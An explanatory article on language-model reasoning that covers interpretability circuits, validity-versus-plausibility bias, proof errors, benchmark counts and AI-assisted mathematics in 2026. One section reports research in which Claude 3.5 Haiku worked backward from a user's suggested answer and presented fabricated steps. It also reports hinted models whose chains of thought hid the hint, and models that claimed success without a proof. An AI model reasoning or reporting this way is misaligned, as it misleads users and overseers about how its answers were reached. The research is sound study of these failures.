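People's performance also depends on how a problem is worded. In a test that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people get this wrong, and many choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back.

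Now suppose the rule is "anyone drinking beer must be an adult" and the cards show beer, cola, 25 years old and 16 years old. Most people correctly choose the beer and the 16-year-old, although the logic hasn't changed.

These people's success with the second version can't come only from a formal rule that they apply equally well to any subject, though their answers to the first version aren't enough to show that they don't understand the word "if". A drop in a model's accuracy supports the same limited conclusion, provided that the new version isn't harder in some other way.

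Researchers can learn more about a drop in accuracy by removing one possible cause at a time. The drop for phi-2 on GSM-Symbolic went away when the model no longer had to do the arithmetic, which suggests that arithmetic caused it. If a drop remains after such a change, reading the wrong answers may help explain it, because accuracy scores don't distinguish between kinds of mistake. A model that answers no to the chameleon unpuzzle and repeats the proof for 13, 15 and 17 has probably recalled the old puzzle, whereas one that sets up the right pairs but miscounts them has made a different mistake.

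## What the network computes when it draws an inference

A model that follows a rule and a model that uses a shortcut can give the same answer to every problem in a test. Researchers can sometimes tell the two models apart by looking at the numbers each network computes before it answers, and by changing some of those numbers.

### How researchers test the parts of a network

A language model updates its hidden states layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. A circuit is a set of these parts that together perform a particular task. Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

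Researchers find circuits mainly through activation patching. They run the model on one prompt and save its internal values. They then run it on a second prompt with a different correct answer, but replace the output of one attention head with that head's saved output. If the model's answer shifts towards the first prompt's answer, that head carries information that the model uses to tell the two prompts apart.

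Researchers can also disable a head by setting its output to zero or to an average. A circuit is necessary if the model fails without it, and sufficient if the model still succeeds when only the circuit works normally. A circuit can pass both tests without being unique, since several different circuits may produce the same behaviour (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026).

### Roles that don't depend on the word

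In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues gave Llama3-70B two examples of a three-word pattern, such as "cat pen cat" and "sun map sun", and then an unfinished one, such as "cup dog". The right continuation is "cup", because the third word repeats the first (the ABA rule). In other prompts, the third word repeats the second (ABB). The researchers picked the words at random, so associations between words couldn't help. The model was right 95% of the time.

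The paper describes three stages by which the network completes a three-word pattern. Attention heads in early layers compare the words in each finished pattern and mark the third word with its role, A or B. Heads in middle layers use these roles to predict which role comes next. Heads in late layers then look up the word that has that role in the unfinished pattern.

To test the first stage, the researchers compared patterns like "cat pen cat" and "pen cat cat". Both end in "cat", but that final word has role A in the first and role B in the second. When they replaced the early heads' output at that word with their output from the other prompt, the model shifted towards the other rule's answer. Since the word was the same in both, the heads' output must have carried its role. Disabling the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer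 to zero. Disabling unimportant heads in the same layers had the same effect only when hardly any heads were left.

This is good evidence that the computation works for arbitrary words, though the heads' outputs still contained traces of the particular word. A role in a three-word pattern is also little more than a position, and is much simpler than a variable in a proof.

The circuit needs only two examples to generalise, which works here because the prompts follow only two rules. If a similar circuit is active when a model processes its own results for n = 1, 2 and 3, it would make the model more likely to continue the pattern, whether or not the pattern is guaranteed to hold. Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

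The circuit can be present in a model that usually gets the task wrong. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found the same three stages in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Gemma followed the ABA rule 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten. When Wessel patched the circuit's values from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt, accuracy rose to 88%. This shows that Gemma already had the circuit for using the rule, but the signal reaching it was too weak. It doesn't show that Gemma could have worked out the rule from one example, because the patched values carried information about the rule.

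Whether a network develops such a mechanism depends on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. In one version of the training data, each word always had the same role, so a model could identify the rule from the third word without comparing it with the others. To see what the models had learned, Li and Webb swapped the internal signal for the third word's role and counted how often the answer changed to the other rule's. It changed 98% of the time in models trained on words without fixed roles, but almost never in models trained only on words with fixed roles. Both kinds of model had nearly perfect accuracy on problems like those in training.

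When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, models trained with fixed roles and only 100 words failed, but models with larger vocabularies still worked. More varied problems also helped. With 100 words, swapping the signal changed 5% of the answers when there were two rules and 95% when there were ten. Networks without attention heads also developed the mechanism, so the data mattered more than the architecture.

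### Circuits for deduction

*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) studies propositional logic problems such as "A or B implies C. D implies E. A is true. B is false. D is true. What is the truth value of C?" The model has to write a short proof, which should start with "A is true". To get the first word right, it must find the rule about C and then the fact that makes the rule apply.

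In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers found four families of attention heads, which respectively find the relevant rule, move information about it, pick out the relevant fact and choose the answer. They let only 13 heads respond to the actual question and fixed all the others at the values they have when the question is about E. This preserved 94% of the model's normal preference for the right first word. Leaving out any one of the four families reduced the figure to 17% or less.

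The evidence covers only the first word of the proof, in a model that gets about 83% of these problems right. When the models made mistakes on "or" problems, the first word was always wrong, such as B when the relevant fact was that A is true. Neatly separated stages don't guarantee accuracy, and tiny three-layer networks trained on the same task were almost perfect even though they mixed the steps together.

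*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that four models worked in stages across 11 rules of propositional logic. The stated facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers, regardless of their order in the prompt. But the study analysed only problems that the models answered correctly, so it can't show what happens when an inference fails. Some of Llama's and Mistral's correct answers were also probably guesses, because these models got only 60% to 67% of the true-or-false questions right.

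A circuit for syllogisms looks less like logic. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) gave GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, the text "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They counted the model as right if it scored C higher than B. Early attention heads raise B's score because B followed "A are" earlier in the text. A later head detects that B has appeared twice and lowers B's score, which leaves C with the higher score.

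This correction doesn't work for every valid syllogism. "No C are B. All A are B. Therefore, no A are" should also end in C, but GPT-2 preferred B on 92% of syllogisms of this form. Someone who understood why the conclusion follows would not be misled so consistently by the order of the terms. GPT-2 reached at least 60% accuracy on only four of 15 valid forms, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four. The circuit shows how a network can reach valid conclusions without a general rule, but GPT-2 Medium is very weak by current standards, and later models may reach them differently.

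*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) is the most relevant study to errors in long derivations, because it examines heads that are active while a model writes its steps. At each step of the study's problems, the model must choose a premise, decide whether it needs another, and choose a rule. In five open models, patching about 3% of the heads for each decision restored nearly all of the model's normal preference for the right premise or rule, and 60% to 85% of its preference about when to stop adding premises.

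They then disabled the heads for all three decisions, along with those that read the relevant facts and rules. The models went on writing steps in the right format, but almost none of the steps were correct. Disabling random heads did much less harm. Some of the damage may come from the method, since setting a head to zero can disrupt whatever else depends on it. Scores on a general knowledge test also fell. Still, the experiment shows that a model can keep writing what looks like a derivation after it has lost the ability to choose the right premises.

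### Subtraction by partial rules

Models must have seen the simple algorithms for arithmetic many times, but *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found no sign that models use these algorithms when they answer immediately. The paper studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama3-8B and three other models. The circuit it found in Llama3-8B accounts for 96% of the model's performance on such prompts. Most of the computation happens in the feed-forward networks, where about 200 neurons per layer are enough.

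Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable pattern. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

As a simplified example of how this can produce an exact answer, suppose the problem is 226 − 68. One group of neurons favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results below 165. Only 158 fits all three, so it gets the highest score, although no neuron has done the subtraction.

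If the partial rules always single out the right number, the model will be as accurate as if it used column subtraction. It will be less accurate on inputs that the rules don't cover. Column subtraction works for numbers of any length, whereas a neuron that favours results from 150 to 180 is useless for nine-digit numbers. The study used only numbers up to about 1,000 and gave the model no room for written working, so it doesn't show how models subtract when they write out each digit.

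Yang and colleagues found their three-stage circuit in Llama3-70B, which was also one of the four models. The same network can therefore compute with abstract roles in one task and combine partial rules in another.

### Believable conclusions

"All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats." This argument is valid, assuming canines exist, but its conclusion is false. A reasoner who judges arguments by whether their conclusions are believable will reject it.

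In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) asked ten models whether syllogisms like this one were valid. The table shows Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy when it answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first.

| Argument | Conclusion | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 99% |
| Valid | False | 61% | 93% |
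| Invalid | True | 68% | 87% |
| Invalid | False | 98% | 100% |

To find out why, the researchers averaged the model's internal values for arguments it called valid and subtracted the average for arguments it called invalid. The result is a validity direction in the space of internal values. They calculated a second direction in the same way from single statements that the model called true or false. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 in the two main models (1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated). Directions for two unrelated concepts had cosine similarities of −0.17 to 0.13 with the validity direction.

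The similarity affects the model's answers. Adding or subtracting the truth direction in certain late layers often reversed the model's answer about whether an argument was valid, and the validity direction could reverse its answer about whether a statement was true. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from training text, because most written arguments that are valid also have true premises. Training on such text would do little to teach a model to separate the two ideas.

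Pushing Qwen2.5-32B's internal values away from judgements of truth reduced the effect of believability on its accuracy from 35 percentage points to 7, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%.

Content affects people's logical judgements too, as with Wason's cards. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that both people and models judged syllogisms more accurately when the content supported the logic. This bias alone therefore doesn't show that a model has no grasp of validity.

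The bias could make overgeneralisation hard for a model to spot. If a few examples suggest a rule that happens to be true, inferring the rule from them is invalid, but the conclusion is believable. When answering directly, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 32% of invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions.

Written reasoning reduced the bias in all the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, but the two directions remained as similar as before. The model may therefore reach its verdict in a different way when it reasons in writing. In an experiment that supports this possibility, *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) disabled three heads in Gemma-4-26B that help it recognise relations between objects in pictures. The accuracy of its direct answers fell to chance, but it was right 100% of the time when it reasoned in writing first. We may therefore learn little about how a model reasons in a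 long chain of thought by studying the circuit it uses for direct answers.

Writing out the reasoning doesn't always remove the bias, however. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often wrote plausible-looking steps that ended in the believable verdict, for example by relying on the fact that birds aren't cows. The study's prompts allowed at most 512 tokens of reasoning, which is very little for a reasoning model.

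### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when a user gave it a hard calculation and a suggested answer. The model sometimes worked backward from the suggested answer to find an intermediate result that would lead to it, then presented the steps in the usual order.

Suppose a user asks for 5 × cos(5000), rounded down to a whole number, and adds that they got 4. A model that can't calculate the cosine might divide 4 by 5 and write: "cos(5000) = 0.8. 5 × 0.8 = 4. Rounded down, this is 4." The cosine is actually about 0.155 (with the angle in radians), so the right answer is 0, but the text reads like a calculation that confirms the user's answer.

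The network uses the answer to get the cosine, then uses the cosine to support the answer. This is circular in the same way as a proof that assumes its conclusion. The written text shows only the step from the cosine to the answer, so a graph of the written steps has no cycle. The only visible sign of the circularity is that 0.8 appears without any working, like an unsupported premise.

Mathematicians often work backwards from a goal too, and this does no harm if they can then justify each step without relying on the goal. The reasoning here is faulty because the suggested answer is the only support for 0.8.

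A reader who can't look inside the network can test for this by changing the user's suggestion. If the user says they got 3 and the model now writes that the cosine is 0.6, the suggestion must have determined the "calculation".

The written chain of thought may not mention such an influence. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes an experiment in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models' answers, but the chains of thought often didn't mention the hints.

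### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Other experiments have tested whether models need the content of their written steps. Quanta Magazine reports that in 2025 Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and that the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Even when the researchers trained the model only on correct traces, it sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct solution.

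In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that strings of meaningless dots could sometimes work in place of a readable chain of thought. This is possible because the network performs a computation at every position in the text, including the dots, and later positions can use the results.

Dots can't replace every kind of working. When a model writes "15 + 15 = 30", the 30 goes back in at the first layer, so the whole network can use it for the next step. A dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. Dots should therefore help most with problems that split into parts the network can work on in parallel, and least with long derivations in which each step depends on the one before.

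A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, measured how much individual steps matter in ordinary chains of thought. According to Quanta Magazine, 30% to 60% of the steps that leading open models wrote when answering maths questions had "minimal causal impact" on the answer. Removing half the steps hardly reduced accuracy.

A model may have used a step even if the step seems to have little effect. Suppose a model finds that six points on a circle give 31 regions, first from the formula and then by counting. Deleting either calculation leaves the answer unchanged because the other still supports it, so each would seem to have no effect. The estimate also implies that between 40% and 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect.

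Nguyen and colleagues provide evidence that the steps a model writes can affect what it does next. In one test, they changed the premise that a model had just chosen in its chain, so that a different rule applied. The model's choice of rule changed to match, and they identified heads that read the written premise. The text was part of the computation in this test, though the format was rigid, with each step naming its premises and its rule.

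A model rewarded for its final answer can earn the reward even if its written steps didn't produce that answer. Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains of thought.

### When an error in the text is an error in the reasoning

If the task is to write a proof, an invalid step is a fault in the proof, whatever happened inside the network. The step may or may not also show how the model reached its conclusion.

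Suppose a model lists the first five cases of the circle problem and then states the doubling rule. It may have inferred the rule from those cases, or it may have recalled a doubling rule from similar problems and listed the cases only because solutions usually do. The text would be the same and the proof would be bad either way, but the model would have overgeneralised from its own examples only if it inferred the rule from them.

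Researchers could distinguish the two by deleting the list and having the model continue from there many times. If it states the doubling rule just as often without the list, the examples didn't lead it to the rule. Researchers would have to stop the model from working out the cases again, or count only the continuations in which it doesn't. They could test a suspected circular proof in a similar way, by deleting the premise that restates the conclusion. If the model still reaches the conclusion just as often, that premise probably played no part in producing it.

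Outsiders usually can't run such tests on the original reasoning of the leading commercial models. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought. In 2026, OpenAI published the reasoning behind a famous geometry result as a summary that two experts had rewritten with another model's help. A gap in such a summary may come from the rewriting rather than from the model that found the proof.

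## How often stronger models make these errors

If overgeneralisation and circularity come mainly from weak reasoning, both should become rarer as models improve. Guo and colleagues' 200 proof problems allow a rough comparison of ten models from 2024 and 2025.

### Counts for ten models

Guo and colleagues report each type of error as a share of a model's incorrect proofs. A better model has fewer incorrect proofs, so an error can become rarer even if its share stays the same. The table therefore converts the shares into approximate numbers of proofs out of 200. In each cell, the first number is based on Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments and the second on GPT-5's.

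| Model | Correct | Overgeneralised | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 28 / 35 | 17 / 36 | 7 / 5 |
| o1 | 28 / 37 | 9 / 28 | 14 / 7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 29 / 33 | 24 / 30 | 10 / 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30 / 37 | 9 / 23 | 9 / 2 |
| o4-mini | 42 / 65 | 3 / 5 | 5 / 1 |
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 49 / 61 | 17 / 31 | 5 / 3 |
| o3 | 65 / 86 | 4 / 5 | 8 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 74 / 76 | 21 / 30 | 5 / 4 |
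| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025) | 118 / 110 | 0 / 17 | 5 / 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 119 / 115 | 1 / 15 | 4 / 4 |

The judges' counts of overgeneralisation are similar for o3 and o4-mini, but not for most of the other models. Between the January and May versions of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini's count rose from 17 to 21, while GPT-5's fell from 36 to 30. By GPT-5's count, the two Gemini models overgeneralised about half as often as the weakest models, but they also wrote about half as many incorrect proofs.

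Both judges found plain violations of logic in between 64% and 83% of the incorrect proofs by o3 and o4-mini, a larger share than for any other model. The low counts for these two models therefore don't mean that their proofs were more logical.

The counts for circularity are too small to show whether better models reason in circles less often. The May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had about five circular proofs among 82 incorrect ones, or 6%. With a true rate of 3%, it would produce five or more about one time in ten, and with a true rate of 8%, it would produce at most five over a third of the time.

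Guo and colleagues also tested two newer models, but broke down errors by type only for the ten models in the table. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the proofs, Gemini 3 Pro proved 56.5% of the problems, slightly fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. When GPT-5 judged them, Gemini 3 Pro proved 63.5%, 6 to 8.5 points more than the older versions. Either difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did better, proving 66.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge and 76% with GPT-5.

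A strict judge may have lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score. Guo and colleagues say their judge tends to be too strict, and Gonzalez and colleagues report that human experts passed 86.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's proofs on QEDBench, though the problems were different. Strictness also shrinks the differences between models' scores. If a judge rejects 30% of correct proofs and all flawed ones, a model that is right 75% of the time scores 52.5% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 63%, so a 15-point gap shrinks to 10.5 points.

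But strictness probably explains only part of the low scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and human ones was 0.87, which is consistent with about four disagreements in 60. Even if the judge was too strict all four times, the model's true score would be about 66% instead of 59%. Guo and colleagues didn't compare the judge's verdicts with human ones for Gemini 3 Pro.

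### Yu Tsumura's 554th problem

Soon after several companies' systems had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Frieder and Hart (2025), in *No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem*, described a much shorter test that 16 models failed. The problem comes from a public website that also gives a solution. It concerns a group, which is a collection of operations that a solver can combine and undo, such as the ways of rearranging a pack of cards. Two elements x and y generate the group and satisfy

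xy² = y³x and yx² = x³y.

The task is to prove that the group is trivial, meaning that x and y both equal 1, the operation that changes nothing.

The first equation says that xy²x⁻¹ = y³, so xy²ᵏx⁻¹ = y³ᵏ for every whole number k. Applying this twice gives x²y⁸x⁻² = y¹⁸, and applying it a third time gives x³y⁸x⁻³ = y²⁷. The second equation says that x³ = yx²y⁻¹, so x³y⁸x⁻³ also equals y(x²y⁸x⁻²)y⁻¹, which is y¹⁸. Therefore y²⁷ = y¹⁸, and y⁹ = 1. Since x²y⁴x⁻² = y⁹ = 1, y⁴ = 1 as well. Then y = y⁹ · y⁻⁸ = 1, and the second equation gives x = 1.

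Each step is easy, but the solver has to find the right powers among many possible identities. Frieder and Hart suspect that models either make an algebraic error before they find the right identities or don't search deeply enough. Each model had one attempt. Six made unwarranted claims and five made algebraic errors. GPT-4o, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 left the argument incomplete. Frieder and Hart describe such models as giving up and declaring success before making much progress. This resembles what happened in the Eulerian proofs.

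o3's mistake was close to overgeneralisation. From xy²x⁻¹ = y³, it inferred that xyx⁻¹ must also be a power of y. The equation shows this only for y² and its powers. Suppose that y adds 1 to a number and x multiplies it by 1.5. Then xy²x⁻¹ divides by 1.5, adds 2 and multiplies by 1.5, which amounts to adding 3, so the equation holds. But xyx⁻¹ adds 1.5, which no whole number of additions of 1 can do. (The inference is correct if some positive power of y is 1, but o3 also relied on it in the other case.)

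A follow-up study, *No LLM Aced Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem*, examined 31 models from 2025 and 2026 and found that none could solve the problem "stably", though some may have occasionally produced correct proofs. The study predates the strongest models of late 2026, so one of those may well solve it reliably.

The problem is also unusual, since the researchers found it after going through more than 300 group theory problems, few of which caused such consistent failures. *On Some More Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) even presents solutions to open problems in group theory that were obtained with help from ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models suggested strategies, found known results and designed computer searches, and the human researchers checked every argument.

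### New mathematics in 2026

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved this conjecture (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Because the conjecture is about how the maximum grows with n, the disproof has to cover an infinite family of arrangements, not just one.

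In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture says that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant, then another polynomial map can undo it. Anyone can check the counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and, in October, released results on 372 of them. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Most of the others prove or disprove general statements, so a few worked examples would not have been enough. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired another 14, together about 5% of the total. Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal at the frontier of mathematics.

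Lists of successes can't give an error rate, because they leave out the failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore chose 68 open Erdős problems in advance and tested five AI systems on them, with a budget of up to $300 per problem. The systems had to write their proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

### How a formal proof excludes the two errors

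In Lean, a proof of a general claim is a function that works for every case. For example, a proof of the false claim that every positive whole number divisible by 4 and 6 is divisible by 24 would have to take any such number n, along with proofs that 4 and 6 divide it, and return a proof that 24 divides n. Separate proofs for 24, 48 and 72 don't form such a function. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, leaves n unspecified, so the proof can use only what its inputs provide.

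Someone could add the assumption that n = 24k for some k as another input. The kernel would then accept the proof, but it would prove a different theorem that covers only multiples of 24.

A proof in Lean also can't cite the theorem it proves, because it may cite only results Lean has already added, and Lean adds a theorem only after the kernel has checked its proof. In a proof by induction, the case n + 1 relies on the case n, and Lean lets an author write this as a reference back to the theorem at a smaller value. Lean translates that reference into the principle of induction before the kernel checks the proof, so the checked proof doesn't cite its own theorem.

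These rules prevent cycles, but an author can still include the conclusion among a theorem's assumptions or declare it as an axiom. The kernel accepts both, so someone must also read the theorem's assumptions and the axioms it depends on.

The checks on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed, covered these points. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes how they used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The two were identical, so Alpöge's theorem had no extra assumption in its statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof.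 Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) scanned all 175,187 files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

A version of about 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and Rubinstein checked and confirmed it too. The first version was therefore more than 200 times longer than necessary.

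About 42% of OpenAI's October results came with complete Lean proofs, but by 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. That comparison matters because Lean can verify a proof of a formal statement even if the statement differs from the original problem.

### What a model does alone and with a checker

With a proof checker, even a model that usually fails can reliably produce a correct proof. Suppose a model writes a correct formal proof in only 1% of its attempts. In 500 independent attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of writing at least one, and Lean will reject the faulty ones, so readers never see them. The certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that Alpöge and Claude could produce a correct proof, but not how often Claude's drafts overgeneralised or assumed their conclusion.

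Rubinstein is working separately with Claude, Codex and Gemini on a guide that explains the proof in ordinary language. The 22 November version is 265 pages long but relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright, although the Lean version has no unproved steps.

Developers also use language models to check proofs written in prose. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes one such system, built on Nvidia's open Nemotron model. For each problem, the model writes 128 proofs and checks each distinct one 64 times. The system accepts a proof only if at least 60 checks yield a usable verdict and all the usable verdicts give it full marks. Otherwise, the model revises its best attempts, for up to eight rounds in total. If no proof ever passes, the system submits the highest-ranked one.

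The same model performs all 60 checks, so it may miss the same circular step each time, in which case 60 approvals are little more evidence than one. If the checks were independent, a grader that accepts 38% of flawed proofs, as GPT-5.2 Pro did in QEDBench, would have about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of accepting the same flawed proof 60 times in a row. Requiring all 60 approvals also rejects some correct proofs. With independent checks, a correct proof that passes each one 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of passing all 60.

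### Research proofs written in prose

The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published. Experts mark the proofs, which the systems write in prose. The first batch of problems, which *First Proof* (2026) introduced in February, was an informal trial. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that the models together solved about eight of the ten problems but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that models sometimes cited a known result as if it were stronger than it is, or made a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation.

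In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) ran the systems themselves. Four systems attempted ten new problems without human help, and 30 mathematicians reviewed the proofs. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports that the best system solved six. That system, from ETH Zurich, was a harness, which is software that calls models many times and has them check one another's work. Three problems remained unsolved. Johannes Schmitt, a member of the ETH team, said that some attempts lacked one crucial idea, while others had the right structure but didn't work out every detail.

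The systems almost never declined to answer, even when they had no proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports 39 submissions out of a possible 40, and the missing one was due to a technical failure.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collects the errors that referees found in some of these submissions. It excludes one system because its proofs contained so many errors, and keeps only proofs on which the referees agreed. This leaves three correct proofs and 13 flawed ones, with 24 distinct errors. Each error is labelled with the faulty passage and an explanation of what is wrong, but not with a type such as overgeneralisation.

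The third batch, in October 2026, discouraged wrong answers because an incorrect proof could get a negative score, while a blank or an openly partial result got zero for correctness. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven of the ten problems for $36, and that ProofCouncil, the ETH team's harness, solved nine for $1,888. It says that both had improved by two problems since June, so it must be counting the June results differently from Castelvecchi. These counts may include solutions with minor errors that were easy to fix.

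The gap between seven and nine gives some idea of what checking adds, at about 52 times the cost, but ProofCouncil also had more computation and other models' ideas to draw on. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five base models for ProofCouncil, including GPT-6 Astra, a Pro version of it and Claude Fable 5.1.

GPT-6 Astra submitted something for all ten problems despite the penalty, so it either failed to detect the faults in the other three or detected them and submitted partial results anyway. Anthropic's harness, Siege, left some problems blank. A harness built on the open model Kimi K3 solved none, and all its submissions contained major errors.

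First Proof publishes the referees' reports on all these solutions. Sorting the errors they describe into Guo and colleagues' ten types would give counts for models of late 2026, but a useful estimate would need many more problems. If 7% of incorrect proofs contain an overgeneralisation, Gemini's average for the older models, then only about one in 14 would show the error, but GPT-6 Astra left just three problems unsolved and ProofCouncil one.

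## What the errors imply about understanding

Even an exact error rate for GPT-6 Astra would not settle whether it understands the principles of proof. Its errors are evidence of a lack of understanding only if understanding would have prevented them, and the error rate cannot establish that.

### The argument from error

People who think the errors reveal a lack of understanding reason roughly as follows:

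- Language models draw general conclusions from a few examples and assume what they set out to prove.
- Anyone who understood the principles of proof would not do this.
- So language models do not understand the principles of proof.

The reasoning is valid, and models from 2024 and 2025 certainly made both errors. But the assumption that anyone who understands these principles never breaks them is too strong. It would mean that a mathematician who once generalised too quickly had never understood proof. It is more plausible that people who understand the principles seldom break them.

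In that case, how often a model makes the errors matters more than whether it ever does. Suppose that a reasoner who understands the principles breaks them in 5% of proofs, and one who doesn't understand them breaks them in 50%. Exactly one bad proof in ten is about 32 times more likely from the first reasoner, while exactly five in ten is about 4,000 times more likely from the second. A few striking failures therefore prove little without a count of the successes, and concluding from them that models never understand logic would also be overgeneralising.

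Mahdavi and colleagues make a stronger version of the argument because they look at the pattern of errors in olympiad solutions. Models relied more on examples and on trial and error when a problem asked for a final answer, and more often invented facts or proposed a method without justifying it when it didn't. Inventing facts was the most common fallacy in four of the five models.

The errors follow the form of the problem more closely than careless slips probably would. They seem to fill gaps, with a guess where the answer was unknown or a made-up theorem where a link was missing. The problems were a good test of reasoning because the committees that choose them look for original ideas, so it is hard to assemble a solution from standard pieces. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that the right answers often came from pattern recognition or shortcuts.

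However, while some of the mistakes suggested that a model lacked a basic concept, others were superficial and easy to repair. Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no objective way to tell the two apart, and the argument from error depends on doing so. Some faults may have arisen when the models wrote up their solutions. The chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini suggest that vague claims such as "it is easy to show that" often appeared because the model had trouble deciding which calculations to include.

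### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group found that a model could do as well with irrelevant reasoning traces as with correct ones, hypothesises that models do "approximate retrieval" instead of reasoning. He told Quanta Magazine that this lies between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his account, a model produces new text that resembles many texts from its training, rather than returning a stored text as ordinary retrieval does, so it can combine parts of different solutions in a way that nobody has written before.

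On this account, a chain of thought works like mumbling to jog one's memory. The words don't have to describe how the model finds its answer, as long as they make a useful continuation more probable. Kambhampati argues that, given how developers train these models, it would be much harder for them to describe each step truthfully before solving a problem than to guess the solution. He also thinks mathematics and programming suit such a system because a program can check the results. A model can then learn to combine plausible steps that pass the check without learning a general procedure.

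If models reproduce the usual form of a solution, that would explain both errors. Many textbook solutions list a few small cases and then state a rule, and almost every proof ends with the statement being proved. A model that copies this form will write the rule after the cases and the desired conclusion at the end, whether or not the earlier lines support them.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of how models explain things in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* They distinguish between proposing hypotheses and testing them, and argue that models on their own only propose them. Overgeneralisation fits this description well, since a pattern in three cases is a reasonable hypothesis, but the model has not tested it.

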